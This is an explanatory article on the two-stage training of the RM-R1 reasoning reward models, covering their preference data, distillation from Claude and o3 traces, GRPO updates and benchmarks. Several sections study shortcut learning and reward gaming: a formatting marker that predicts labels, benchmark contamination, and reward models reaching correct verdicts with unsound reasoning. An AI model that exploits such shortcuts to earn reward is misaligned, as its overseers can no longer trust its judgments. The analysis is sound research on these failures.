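# Two-stage training of the RM-R1 reward models by distillation and reinforcement learning

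## What RM-R1 is trained to do, and on what data

RM-R1 is a family of six language models that judge the answers of other language models. Given a prompt and two answers, an RM-R1 model writes an assessment and then names the better answer. Its twelve developers, most of them at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, made the models, code and training data public. *RM-R1* first appeared as a preprint in May 2025 (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), and a revised version was published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026 (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026).

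Training has up to two stages. In the first, distillation, a model learns to reproduce written reasoning from stronger models. In the second, reinforcement learning, it writes its own reasoning and is rewarded when its verdict matches the recorded preference. Chen and colleagues argue that neither stage is enough alone. They say distilled models tend to overfit to patterns in the reasoning they copied, while models that go straight to reinforcement learning often rely on superficial features of the answers.

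### Reward models and their kinds

Developers commonly finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. The reward model stands in for human raters, who could not read all the answers that training produces. Its mistakes carry over to the language model, which learns to write long answers, for example, if the reward model gives higher scores to them.

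Reward models usually learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the preferred answer. Choosing the better of two answers is easier for annotators than giving each one a number, and it produces more consistent labels. People use rating scales differently, so a number that means "good" to one rater can mean "mediocre" to another.

A scalar reward model outputs only a number for each answer. To build one, developers take a language model and replace its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with a layer that produces a single score. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained models of this kind with the standard Bradley-Terry loss:

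$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $r(x, y_c)$ is the score of the preferred answer to prompt $x$, $r(x, y_r)$ is the score of the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the loss is about 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13. The loss depends only on this difference, so the scores have no fixed zero. The method takes little compute to run, but it gives no reasons for its scores.

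A generative reward model keeps the original output layer and writes its judgment as text, which a reader can check. Any model that follows instructions can serve as one: the user shows it a prompt and two answers and asks which answer is better. In 2024, Liu and colleagues observed that generative models often judged less accurately than scalar ones, because nobody had optimized them for choosing between two answers. Chen and colleagues add that the generative models' explanations are often too shallow to support a reliable verdict.

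Chen and colleagues add a category, the reasoning reward model, for generative reward models that reason at length before giving a verdict. For conversational prompts, RM-R1 models built on ordinary instruction-following models first write grading criteria suited to the question. For maths and code, they first solve the problem themselves and then compare the two answers with their own solution. The category is not sharply distinct from ordinary generative models. Chen and colleagues classed a rival, the Self-taught Evaluator, as a generative model in the first version of their paper and as a reasoning model in the revised version.

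Other researchers were also developing reward models that reason in writing. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) traces this approach to DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose success made long written reasoning popular. *Reward Reasoning Models* presents a family of models trained by reinforcement learning without any supplied reasoning to imitate. RM-R1 adds a first stage in which the model imitates supplied reasoning.

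An RM-R1 model takes more computing time than a scalar model because it may write up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) before it finishes, while a scalar model reads the answer once and returns a number. Chen and colleagues accept the extra computing time. To reduce the delay in RLHF, they suggest letting the language model write its next batch of answers while the reward model is still judging the previous one.

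### The task in formal terms

The training data $\mathcal{D}$ consists of $N$ preference pairs. Each pair has four parts: a prompt $x$, a first answer $y_a$, a second answer $y_b$, and a label $l$, which is $a$ if the first answer is the preferred one and $b$ if the second is. The reward model, written $r_\theta$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, reads the prompt and both answers together and generates a judgment $j$, a text of $T$ tokens. As in any language model, the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each depending on everything before it:

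$$r_\theta(j \mid x, y_a, y_b) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} r_\theta(j_t \mid x, y_a, y_b, j_{<t})$$

Somewhere in $j$, in practice at the end, stands the predicted label $\hat{l}$. The goal of training is

$$\max_{r_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat{l} = l)\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they do not. The expectation runs over the pairs in the data and over the judgments that the model might write for each. In plain terms, the goal is accuracy: the share of pairs on which the model picks the answer that the label prefers. Guessing at random yields one half.

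The reasoning in $j$ affects this objective only through the verdict it leads to, so a careful assessment and a careless one count the same if both end with the right letter. The model also does not report how much better the winner is, as the gap between two scalar scores would. Within this definition, distillation supplies examples of good judgments to copy, and reinforcement learning, through an algorithm called GRPO, rewards correct verdicts directly.

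### The six models

Three of the models start from Qwen2.5-Instruct, Alibaba's family of general-purpose models, at sizes of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues trained them with both distillation and reinforcement learning, and released them as RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-7B, -14B and -32B.

The other three start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen at the same sizes and are named RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B, -14B and -32B. DeepSeek had already trained these base models on about 800,000 examples to reason like DeepSeek-R1, so Chen and colleagues skipped the distillation stage and applied only reinforcement learning. They also gave these models a much shorter prompt, with instructions to give an impartial verdict in a fixed format but none on how to reason.

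Comparing the two groups therefore does not isolate the effect of distillation. The DeepSeek-distilled models were also distilled, on roughly ninety times as many examples, although their distillation was not the one Chen and colleagues designed for judging pairs of answers.

### Where the preference pairs come from

Chen and colleagues took the pairs from three public collections. Skywork Reward Preference 80K contributed the most pairs. Liu and colleagues had built it by filtering about 378,000 pairs from seven existing data sets down to about 82,000, and Chen and colleagues used five of the Skywork subsets.

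| Source | Pairs | Domain, as Chen and colleagues class it | What decided the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | 29,682 | Reasoning | ArmoRM, a scalar reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | Chat | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | Chat | Human ratings |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Safety | Human annotation |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3) | 2,030 | Chat | ArmoRM |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 8,000 | Reasoning | Which version has the inserted bug |
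| Math-DPO-10K | 10,000 | Reasoning | Preference between solution steps |
| **Total** | **72,146** | | |

The two Magpie subsets are fully synthetic. The Magpie method gives a language model only the part of its chat format that comes before a user's message. The model then generates a plausible user question and answers it. ArmoRM scored five answers to each question; the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Liu and colleagues kept the top 30 percent of the maths pairs and of the coding pairs, ranked by average score, and the top 10 percent of everything else.

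OffsetBias targets biases in reward models, such as a preference for longer answers. Its rejected answers look well formed but contain specific errors. In HelpSteer2, people rated each answer on five qualities, and Liu and colleagues used only pairs in which the preferred answer had the higher helpfulness rating. WildGuardMix covers safety. The preferred answer is a refusal if the prompt is harmful and a helpful answer if it is harmless. Liu and colleagues kept only the pairs with adversarial prompts that an earlier version of their own scalar reward model already judged correctly, because adding the rest had reduced its general accuracy. RM-R1 inherited these filtered safety pairs.

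Each pair in Code-Preference-Pairs contains working code and a version into which a model was prompted to insert bugs. Chen and colleagues used 8,000 examples from this dataset and all of Math-DPO-10K, a set of stepwise preferences in mathematical reasoning.

The RM-R1 paper counts 47,682 pairs, or about two thirds, as reasoning tasks, which is probably too high. It counts all of the larger Magpie subset as reasoning, but across all the Magpie pairs that Liu and colleagues selected, only half were maths, 14 percent coding and 6 percent general reasoning. The rest were requests for information, advice, planning and the like. If the subsets that RM-R1 uses have the same mix, the true share of reasoning tasks is nearer 55 percent.

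The origin of the labels matters more, because both stages treat the labels as correct. ArmoRM labelled 31,712 of the pairs (44 percent), GPT-4 another 12 percent, and humans about 19 percent. RM-R1's verdict on a Magpie pair therefore counts as correct when it agrees with ArmoRM, an older scalar reward model. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, by contrast, the reward depends on whether the answer is right. *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, an ICLR 2026 paper that introduces a set of 40 million preference pairs, attributes the weakness of open reward models mainly to preference data that is narrow, synthetically labelled or poorly checked. Liu and colleagues had doubts about ArmoRM, which often rated the answers of a small Llama model above those of much larger ones. However, both answers in a Magpie pair come from the same model, so that bias may not have affected the labels.

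For the Qwen-Instruct models, Chen and colleagues used about 8,700 pairs, 12 percent of the data, for distillation and about 64,000 for reinforcement learning. (These rounded figures sum to slightly more than the table's total.) Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 wrote the reasoning for the distillation pairs. For the DeepSeek-distilled models, the researchers used all of the pairs for reinforcement learning.

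### The subset they left out

The table omits Magpie Ultra, a large part of the Skywork collection whose questions and answers come from Llama 3.1 405B Instruct. It made up about 30 percent of the version that Chen and colleagues started from, or some 23,000 pairs. They found that the rejected answers consistently contained a stray formatting marker, of the kind that opens a turn in a chat transcript, which never appeared in the preferred answers. The rejected answers also tended to run over several turns, while the preferred ones typically had a single turn.

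A model could predict the label from either feature. If it learned to reject whichever answer contained the marker, it would be right on every Magpie Ultra pair without assessing the content. Even if it guessed on the rest of the Skywork data, it would reach about 65 percent accuracy. A reward that checks only the verdict would score this shortcut the same as good judgment, and reinforcement learning would strengthen it. Chen and colleagues removed the whole subset. Most of it was maths and code, so they lost reasoning pairs, which the 18,000 from the two other collections partly replace.

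In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, Nathan Lambert reported that about 5,000 Magpie Ultra prompts overlapped with RewardBench, a benchmark on which Skywork's models held top places. Liu and colleagues deleted the matching pairs and released version 0.2 of their dataset, which RM-R1 uses. Their retrained models performed slightly better overall, and they suspected that many of the deleted pairs contained preferences that conflicted with the benchmark's. A text-matching script still flagged 445 prompts in version 0.2. Because the clean-up had dealt with Magpie Ultra, these prompts are probably in the subsets that RM-R1 kept, although Liu and colleagues think they are harmless.

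### The three benchmarks

Chen and colleagues test their models on three public benchmarks, all of which measure agreement with recorded preferences.

RewardBench was one of the first benchmarks for reward models. Each of its 2,985 items has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and the reward model must rank the preferred answer higher. The four categories of items are chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

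RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect small differences in content regardless of style. It has 1,327 samples in chat, safety, maths and code, each at three levels of difficulty. More than half are maths or code, and Chen and colleagues consider RM-Bench the most reasoning-intensive of the three benchmarks.

RMB is the broadest, with 25,845 instances from 49 real-world scenarios, 37 about helpfulness and 12 about avoiding harm. The reward model must choose between two answers in some instances and pick the best of several in others, a format called best-of-N.

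Accuracy on such tests is only indirect evidence that a reward model is useful in RLHF. Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, points out that such benchmarks publish their prompts with the preferred and rejected answers, so developers can easily train towards them, by accident or on purpose. Wang would rather test reward models by the quality of the language models they help train, but concedes that this takes far more resources. When developers release their training data, as Chen and colleagues did, outsiders can at least search it for overlap with the test items.

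## First stage: learning from reasoning written by Claude and o3

Chen and colleagues expect Qwen2.5-Instruct to judge pairs of answers inconsistently without further training, because it has never been trained on reasoning written for that purpose. In the distillation stage, they fine-tune it on about 8,700 preference pairs, each with a reasoning trace by Claude or o3 and the correct verdict.

### The chain-of-rubrics prompt

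The traces follow a format that Chen and colleagues call chain of rubrics, where a rubric is a list of grading criteria. They gave Claude the same instructions for writing the traces as they gave the Qwen-Instruct models during reinforcement learning.

The model first classifies the task as reasoning or chat. Reasoning tasks include maths, code, and anything that needs specialist knowledge or several steps of inference. Chat tasks include open-ended and factual conversation, stylistic rewriting, safety questions, and general requests for help.

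For a chat task, the model writes criteria suited to the question, gives each one a weight, and explains its choice of criteria and weights. It then compares the two answers on those criteria, quoting or summarising passages from each, and ends with the letter of the better answer.

For a reasoning task, the model writes its own solution to the problem instead of criteria. It then compares the two answers with that solution, checking correctness, completeness and the quality of the reasoning, and gives its verdict in the same form. In both cases the prompt tells the model to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the chatbots.

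The tasks are split because people value different things in the two kinds of answer. Politeness, for example, is easy to state as a criterion for a conversation, while a maths answer mainly has to be right. Both branches have weaknesses. In the chat branch, the weights are not used in any calculation because the prompt does not require a score for each criterion, so a model can give accuracy a weight of 40 percent and still decide on other grounds. In the reasoning branch, a model that solves the problem wrongly may reject the correct answer because it differs from its own solution.

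### How Claude and o3 wrote the traces

Chen and colleagues give two slightly inconsistent accounts of how the traces were written. In the main text, a stronger model writes a trace "justifying why" the labelled answer is the right choice, which suggests that the model had the label from the start. The appendix describes two passes, and only the second seems to have used the label.

In the first pass, Claude received the chain-of-rubrics prompt with a pair of answers and wrote a trace ending in a verdict. About 25 percent of these traces were wrong, mostly on harder chat tasks. Claude probably did not know the labels, since it would then have made fewer mistakes. In their code documentation, Chen and colleagues also mention the correct answer only as an input to the second pass.

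In that second pass, o3 received the original prompt, Claude's wrong trace and the correct verdict, and wrote a new trace leading to that verdict. If the 25 percent figure holds for the final set, o3 wrote about 2,200 of the traces and Claude about 6,500.

The researchers chose this order after reading the two models' output. They found that Claude did well on easier tasks and paid attention to safety, while o3 did better on hard questions of helpfulness but tended to put helpfulness ahead of safety. Because Claude goes first, o3 works on a safety pair only if Claude has misjudged it, and o3 is then told which answer to defend.

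Claude's traces are therefore judgments that turned out to match the label, while o3 was given the label and wrote an explanation to fit it. A capable model can usually argue for either answer, so o3 could write its explanation without working out which answer was better. The Qwen model trained on these traces has to imitate the reasoning on new pairs without being given the label.

This matters most when the label is doubtful, as some of ArmoRM's labels may be. The pairs where Claude disagreed with the label probably include some where the label is wrong or either answer could reasonably be preferred. For these pairs, the procedure replaces Claude's judgment with o3's argument for the labeled preference, and o3 has no way to dispute the label.

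Claude's own traces may also be unsound. They passed because they ended with the right letter, which a lucky guess could also produce. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026), who study reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, find that language models can reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning.

### Training on the traces

Each training target $z$ is a trace followed by its verdict. In the notation of the previous section, training minimises the negative log-likelihood of these texts:

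$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\, y_a,\, y_b,\, z)} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log r_\theta(z_t \mid x, y_a, y_b, z_{<t})$$

At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt, the two answers and the trace so far. The loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that Claude or o3 wrote. A token given a probability of 90 percent adds about 0.11 to the loss, while one given 10 percent adds about 2.30. Training changes the parameters so that the recorded text becomes more probable. Chen and colleagues compare this to imitation learning, in which a learner copies the recorded actions of an expert.

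The loss weights every token equally. In a 500-token trace, only one token is the letter that names the better answer, so the loss mostly measures how closely the model matches the wording of the reasoning. The model also gets no credit for an equally good judgment in different words.

Chen and colleagues trained each model for one epoch, or one pass through the 8,700 examples, with a batch size of 128. That comes to about 68 parameter updates. They used smaller learning rates for larger models: $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for the 7B model, $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for the 14B and $2 \times 10^{-6}$ for the 32B. Such a short run probably teaches the model more about how to organise a judgment than about the subjects it will judge.

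### What distillation is meant to add

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already writes some of the time. This works well for maths, where a model that makes several attempts will often get some of them right. For a chat question, the model first needs suitable criteria, and Chen and colleagues report that models trained by reinforcement learning alone, especially small ones, often fail to find good ones. Training first on a few thousand traces with good criteria teaches the model to write criteria that reinforcement learning can then strengthen.

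A question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, an inherited disorder in which red blood cells become stiff and crescent-shaped, illustrates the difference. Answer A is a bare list of eleven symptoms. Answer B introduces the disease, explains seven symptoms and advises the reader to consult a healthcare provider. RM-R1 and a cold-start model, which had gone straight to reinforcement learning, each judged the pair. Both models were built on the 14B version of Qwen2.5-Instruct.

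| | Cold-start model | RM-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and weights | Relevance 40%, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 30% | Accuracy 40%, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20%, helpfulness 10% |
| Main objection | B is less organised, and its introduction may be unnecessary | A includes symptoms that are not typical of the disease |
| Verdict | A | B |

RM-R1 has the better criteria. Both answers are about sickle-cell disease, so relevance hardly separates them, and a person asking about a disease needs correct information above all. The cold-start model did not assess whether the listed symptoms were correct. Chen and colleagues attribute RM-R1's better criteria to knowledge it acquired during distillation, and they say it correctly identified inaccuracies in answer A.

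That second claim is doubtful. Vision loss was one of the two symptoms described as "not typical" in RM-R1's output, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) includes it in a list of 18 complications in its *Site Index*. According to CDC's *Complications of SCD*, sickled cells can block blood vessels in the eye, and a person who has noticed nothing wrong may suddenly develop vision problems that lead to permanent blindness.

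RM-R1's wording is defensible if "typical" means common. HealthLink BC's *Sickle Cell Disease*, from British Columbia's health service, states that patients "can sometimes" have vision problems, most often those with a type called hemoglobin SC disease. The American children's hospital St. Jude describes blindness as rare and notes that the underlying eye damage often causes no symptoms at first. But RM-R1 then marked answer A down for "inaccuracies", and it is not inaccurate to list vision loss as a symptom. The other symptom RM-R1 flagged, painful red or yellow skin lesions, is oddly described, although leg ulcers are also on the CDC list.

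RM-R1 was much less strict with answer B, which claims that the disease can cause dark areas of pigmentation, particularly on the hands and feet. The CDC's list of complications does not include changes in skin colour. The list may leave out minor signs, so the claim could have some basis, but it has less official support than vision loss does. RM-R1 quoted the claim in full without objection and described B's symptoms as more representative. It also missed that B, unlike A, leaves out swelling of the hands and feet, which is usually the first symptom according to *Complications and Treatments of Sickle Cell Disease*, an archived CDC page.

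B may still be the better answer, since its explanations would help most readers. However, the reason RM-R1 weighted most is weak. Distillation taught the model to prioritize accuracy on a medical question, but judging accuracy requires medical knowledge, which the model may lack. A reader without that knowledge would probably find the trace convincing.

The prompt may have contributed. It classifies factual conversation as chat and tasks that need domain knowledge as reasoning, and this question fits both descriptions. Both models classified it as chat. If RM-R1 had classified it as reasoning, it would have had to write its own list of symptoms before comparing the answers, and might have detected what B left out.

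This is a single example chosen by the developers, so it cannot show how often RM-R1 makes such mistakes or writes better criteria than a cold-start model.

### Why distillation is not the last stage

Chen and colleagues give overfitting as their reason for adding a second stage. For example, if the preferred answer in the traces was usually the one with more explanation, a model could learn to favour explanation even where it is wrong.

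The revised version of their paper supports this with a short mathematical argument. Suppose a robust rule for choosing the better answer is always right, and a shortcut usually agrees with it. Let the two rules disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of the distillation examples and a share $\delta$ of all cases. Switching from the shortcut to the robust rule removes errors on a share $\varepsilon$ of the distillation examples, but on a share $\delta$ of the cases in reinforcement learning. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\delta$, reinforcement learning gives the model a stronger incentive to abandon the shortcut.

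To show that $\varepsilon$ is smaller, they assume that the distillation data keeps only the cases that some judge handled well, a share $\alpha$ of the total, and that the shortcut fails more often on the discarded cases. If $d$ is its failure rate on those, then

$$\delta - \varepsilon = (1 - \alpha)(d - \varepsilon),$$

which is positive whenever $d$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. Suppose that the filter keeps 75 percent of cases, and that the shortcut fails on 2 percent of these and on 20 percent of the rest. It then fails on 6.5 percent of all cases, more than three times the rate in the distillation data.

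They add that a small data set can miss rare failures. If a shortcut fails once in 10,000 cases, a set of 8,700 examples has a 42 percent chance of containing no failures. A set of 64,000 pairs, roughly the number used for reinforcement learning, has a 99.8 percent chance of containing at least one.

The point about sample size applies to RM-R1, but the point about filtering mostly does not, because the researchers had o3 write new traces for the pairs that Claude misjudged. These difficult pairs therefore stayed in the distillation data with the correct verdict attached. If the 8,700 pairs are a fair sample of the whole, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are about equal, and reinforcement learning's only remaining advantage in this argument is that it uses more pairs, which distillation could also do.

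A simpler reason for a second stage is that the distillation loss measures how closely the model reproduces text by Claude and o3, while the goal is a correct verdict. A model can get better at reproducing that text without getting much better at reaching correct verdicts.

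## Second stage: reinforcement learning on the verdict

In the second stage, the model has no reasoning to copy. It reads a preference pair, writes its own judgment, and receives a reward that depends only on the verdict at the end. Chen and colleagues define the reward for a judgment $j$ as

$$\mathcal{R}(x, j) = 2 \cdot \mathbb{1}(\hat{l} = l) - 1,$$

which is 1 if the predicted label matches the recorded one and $-1$ if it does not.

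Researchers call this kind of reward verifiable because a fixed rule computes it. A script finds the letter between two tags at the end of the text and compares it with the label. Under the formula, a judgment with no readable verdict scores $-1$, the same as a wrong answer.

Developers who train reasoning models this way often add a separate reward for correct formatting. Chen and colleagues tried one, saw no significant difference in performance and left it out. They explain in their conference slides that the distilled models already format their judgments properly.

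The full objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_{r_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{R}(x, j)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(r_\theta \,\|\, r_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning. For the Qwen-Instruct models, that is the distilled model, and for the others it is the model DeepSeek released. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the current model's token probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and is zero if the two models are identical.

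Chen and colleagues set the coefficient $\beta$ to 0.001, which makes the penalty weak. If the tokens that the model now writes are typically 2.7 times as probable as they were at the start, the divergence is about 1 per token. That is a large change, but the resulting penalty is only 0.001, while the terms that depend on the reward are usually around 1 in size.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

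Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a variant of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect, so that it can tell whether an output did better or worse than expected. GRPO does without that network and compares each output with others for the same prompt. In RM-R1's case it works as follows:

1. The current model writes seven judgments of the same pair. They differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities.
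2. The rule gives each judgment a reward $R_i$ of 1 or $-1$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the judgment's advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_7)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_7)}$$

4. Training makes the tokens of judgments with a positive advantage more probable and those of judgments with a negative advantage less probable, within limits.

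If five of the seven verdicts are right, the mean reward is $(5 - 2)/7 \approx 0.43$ and the standard deviation is about 0.90. Each right judgment then has an advantage of $(1 - 0.43)/0.90 \approx +0.63$, and each wrong one has $(-1 - 0.43)/0.90 \approx -1.58$.

Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages. The mean would be 0.71 and the standard deviation 0.45, so a right judgment would get $0.29/0.45 \approx +0.63$ and a wrong one $-0.71/0.45 \approx -1.58$. Subtracting the mean cancels any constant added to all the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any change of scale. This also helps to explain why the format reward made no difference. If all seven judgments have the right format, they all earn the same bonus, and subtracting the mean removes it.

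The advantages depend only on how many of the seven verdicts are right:

| Right verdicts out of seven | Advantage of each right judgment | Advantage of each wrong judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.45 | −0.41 |
| 2 | +1.58 | −0.63 |
| 3 | +1.15 | −0.87 |
| 4 | +0.87 | −1.15 |
| 5 | +0.63 | −1.58 |
| 6 | +0.41 | −2.45 |
| 0 or 7 | none | none |

If all seven verdicts agree, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The pair then provides no training signal about judging, and only the small KL penalty still applies. This happens often on easy pairs. For example, a model that judges a pair correctly 90 percent of the time has a 48 percent chance of getting all seven judgments right.

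The rarer outcome gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude. This is useful when a model occasionally solves a hard problem, but harmful when the label is wrong. If six judgments pick the better answer and one picks the worse answer, which is mistakenly labelled as better, the six get $-0.41$ each and the other gets $+2.45$. ArmoRM labelled many of the pairs and probably mislabelled some of them.

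GRPO then maximises

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\frac{1}{|j_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|j_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\Big\}\right]$$

Here $|j_i|$ is the length of judgment $i$ in tokens. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the model being updated gives token $t$, divided by the probability the model gave that token when it wrote the judgment. The ratio starts at 1 and changes as training proceeds.

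The clip function limits how far one batch of judgments can move the model. For a token from a right judgment with an advantage of $+0.63$, raising its probability increases the objective only until the ratio reaches 1.2. For a token from a wrong judgment, lowering its probability increases the objective only until the ratio falls to 0.8. The minimum in the formula keeps the correction active when a probability has moved the wrong way, so if a token from a wrong judgment has become more probable, the objective still pushes its probability back down.

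Every token in a judgment shares the same advantage. If a model chooses good criteria, compares the answers carefully and then names the wrong letter, training makes both the criteria and the letter less probable. Over many pairs, good criteria should still become more probable if they lead to right verdicts more often.

Dividing by $|j_i|$ also means that each token in a wrong judgment of 2,000 tokens gets a quarter of the downward push it would get in a wrong judgment of 500. This weaker penalty may encourage longer judgments for reasons unrelated to their quality.

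### Settings

Each batch contains 1,024 pairs, for which the model writes 7,168 judgments. Chen and colleagues split the batch into mini-batches of 128. If that means 128 pairs, the model is updated eight times before it writes new judgments, and one pass through the 64,000 pairs takes about 500 updates, compared with about 68 in the distillation stage. The prompt and the two answers may take up to 4,096 tokens, and the judgment up to 8,192.

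| Model size | Learning rate, Qwen-Instruct | Learning rate, DeepSeek-distilled | H100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 8 |
| 14B | $7 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 16 |
| 32B | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 32 |

For the Qwen-Instruct models, these learning rates are a fifth to a quarter of those used in distillation.

### What happened during training

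Chen and colleagues trained the 14B version of Qwen2.5-Instruct twice, once without distillation (a cold start) and once after distillation (a warm start). In both runs, they tracked the reward and the length of the judgments.

From the cold start, the judgments grew steadily longer, which Chen and colleagues interpret as the model learning to reason. Near the end, training became unstable and the reward dropped sharply. From the warm start, the judgments began longer, became more concise, and then gradually lengthened again, while the reward rose smoothly.

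The warm start looks better, but distillation was not the only difference between the two runs. The cold-start run's reward gave one point for the right verdict and another for the right format, so its scores range from 0 to 2, while the warm-start run's range from $-1$ to 1, and the heights of the two curves are not comparable. Chen and colleagues also say their basic cold-start setting uses a plainer prompt that does not ask for grading criteria. If this run used that prompt, that would be another reason its judgments started out shorter.

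The cause of the drop is unclear. Chen and colleagues suggest overfitting, which could explain it if the later pairs were new to the model, since an overfitted model should score well on pairs it has already seen. The model may also have begun to format its judgments badly, because the cold-start reward included formatting. Separate curves for the two parts of the reward would help identify the cause.

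### Does reinforcement learning expose shortcuts?

Chen and colleagues' mathematical argument for the second stage, introduced in the previous section, is that a shortcut fails on a share $\varepsilon$ of the distillation examples and on a larger share $\delta$ of the reinforcement learning cases, so training in the second stage pushes the model more strongly to abandon it.

In their proof, a robust rule that always picks the right answer is the best policy under both objectives, so a learner that optimised either one perfectly could adopt it. The objectives differ only in how far this rule outscores other policies, and the argument is therefore about how easily training finds it.

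The proof also simplifies distillation by treating the first stage as minimising wrong verdicts, whereas the real loss trains the model to reproduce whole traces. With that simplification, the two objectives differ only in which cases they cover. Answer-only fine-tuning, which trains a model on the correct verdict without any reasoning, would have the same margin $\delta$ if it used the same 64,000 pairs.

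Chen and colleagues give another reason to expect a larger $\delta$, besides the filtering of distillation data, which RM-R1 mostly avoided. They argue that a model exploring by itself will eventually encounter the rare cases where a shortcut fails. That is plausible for a robot or a game-playing program, whose actions determine what it encounters next. An RM-R1 model explores different judgments, but these don't affect which pairs it sees, so it can encounter only the failures already in the data.

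The proof also assumes that the label is always right. If ArmoRM tended to score longer answers higher, for example, a model that always chose the longer answer would earn a high reward on ArmoRM's pairs, and reinforcement learning would strengthen that tendency.

GRPO adds a difficulty that the proof leaves out. Suppose a model follows a shortcut 99 percent of the time and is given a pair on which the shortcut fails. In 93 percent of such cases, all seven judgments will follow the shortcut and be wrong. Every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the failure. In the remaining cases, usually one judgment departs from the shortcut and gets an advantage of $+2.45$, which strongly reinforces the correct judgment.

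The second stage can therefore correct a shortcut only if the model sometimes judges in another way. Distillation could help by giving the model other ways of judging that it might occasionally use. This is a better argument for combining the two stages than the one in the proof, although Chen and colleagues did not measure how varied the judgments were.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

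The main objection to this stage is that the reward ignores the reasoning. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models that are equally likely to give the right verdict earn the same expected reward, even if one checks the facts and the other counts bullet points.

The reward can still improve reasoning indirectly. On a hard maths problem, a model that works out the solution will probably be right more often than one that guesses from the style of the answers. The risk of poor reasoning is greater on pairs where a superficial feature usually identifies the preferred answer, because careful checking then adds little or no reward.

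Two studies from February 2026 measured what happens to the reasoning. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared models' reasons with those of human experts. They took 1,000 preference pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explain their choices, and had GPT-5 break each explanation into a checklist of three to seven specific points. The tested model lists its five main reasons, and another language model matches them to the checklist, using each reason at most once. A model's rationale consistency is the average share of checklist points that its reasons match.

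One pair of answers in the study came from a request for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. Both o3 and the smaller o3-mini picked the answer the experts preferred. o3 noted that the other answer exceeded the limit and never named the game, and it matched three of the four human points. o3-mini matched none of them and praised the winner's emoji and its "Under 100 Characters" heading without checking the length of either answer.

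Wang and colleagues then trained models with GRPO on HelpSteer3, using one of two rewards. The first depended only on the verdict. The second multiplied the verdict reward by a score for the reasons, so a right verdict with poor reasons received little reward.

| | Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | Rationale consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.05% | 23.85% |
| Verdict reward only | 21.08% | 16.77% |
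| Verdict and reasons | 37.18% | 25.26% |

The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.76 to 61.97 percent under the verdict-only reward but fell to 0.05 percent under the combined reward. The verdict reward rose almost identically in both runs, so it did not reveal that the reasons were getting worse under the verdict-only reward. Rewarding the reasons alone also failed, because the models then gave verdicts that contradicted their reasoning.

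This experiment resembles RM-R1's second stage, but Wang and colleagues did not measure the rationale consistency of any RM-R1 model. Their comparison of benchmark accuracy includes two of the DeepSeek-distilled models, with figures taken from another paper. Their training runs started from newer Qwen3 models, without RM-R1's distillation stage.

The second study, *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), did test RM-R1. It counted how many of a model's right verdicts came with unsound reasons. For each pair, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation and then checked whether the model's reasoning identified the same decisive differences. Gemini based the reference on human comments for HelpSteer3, but had only the label for the other two benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference.

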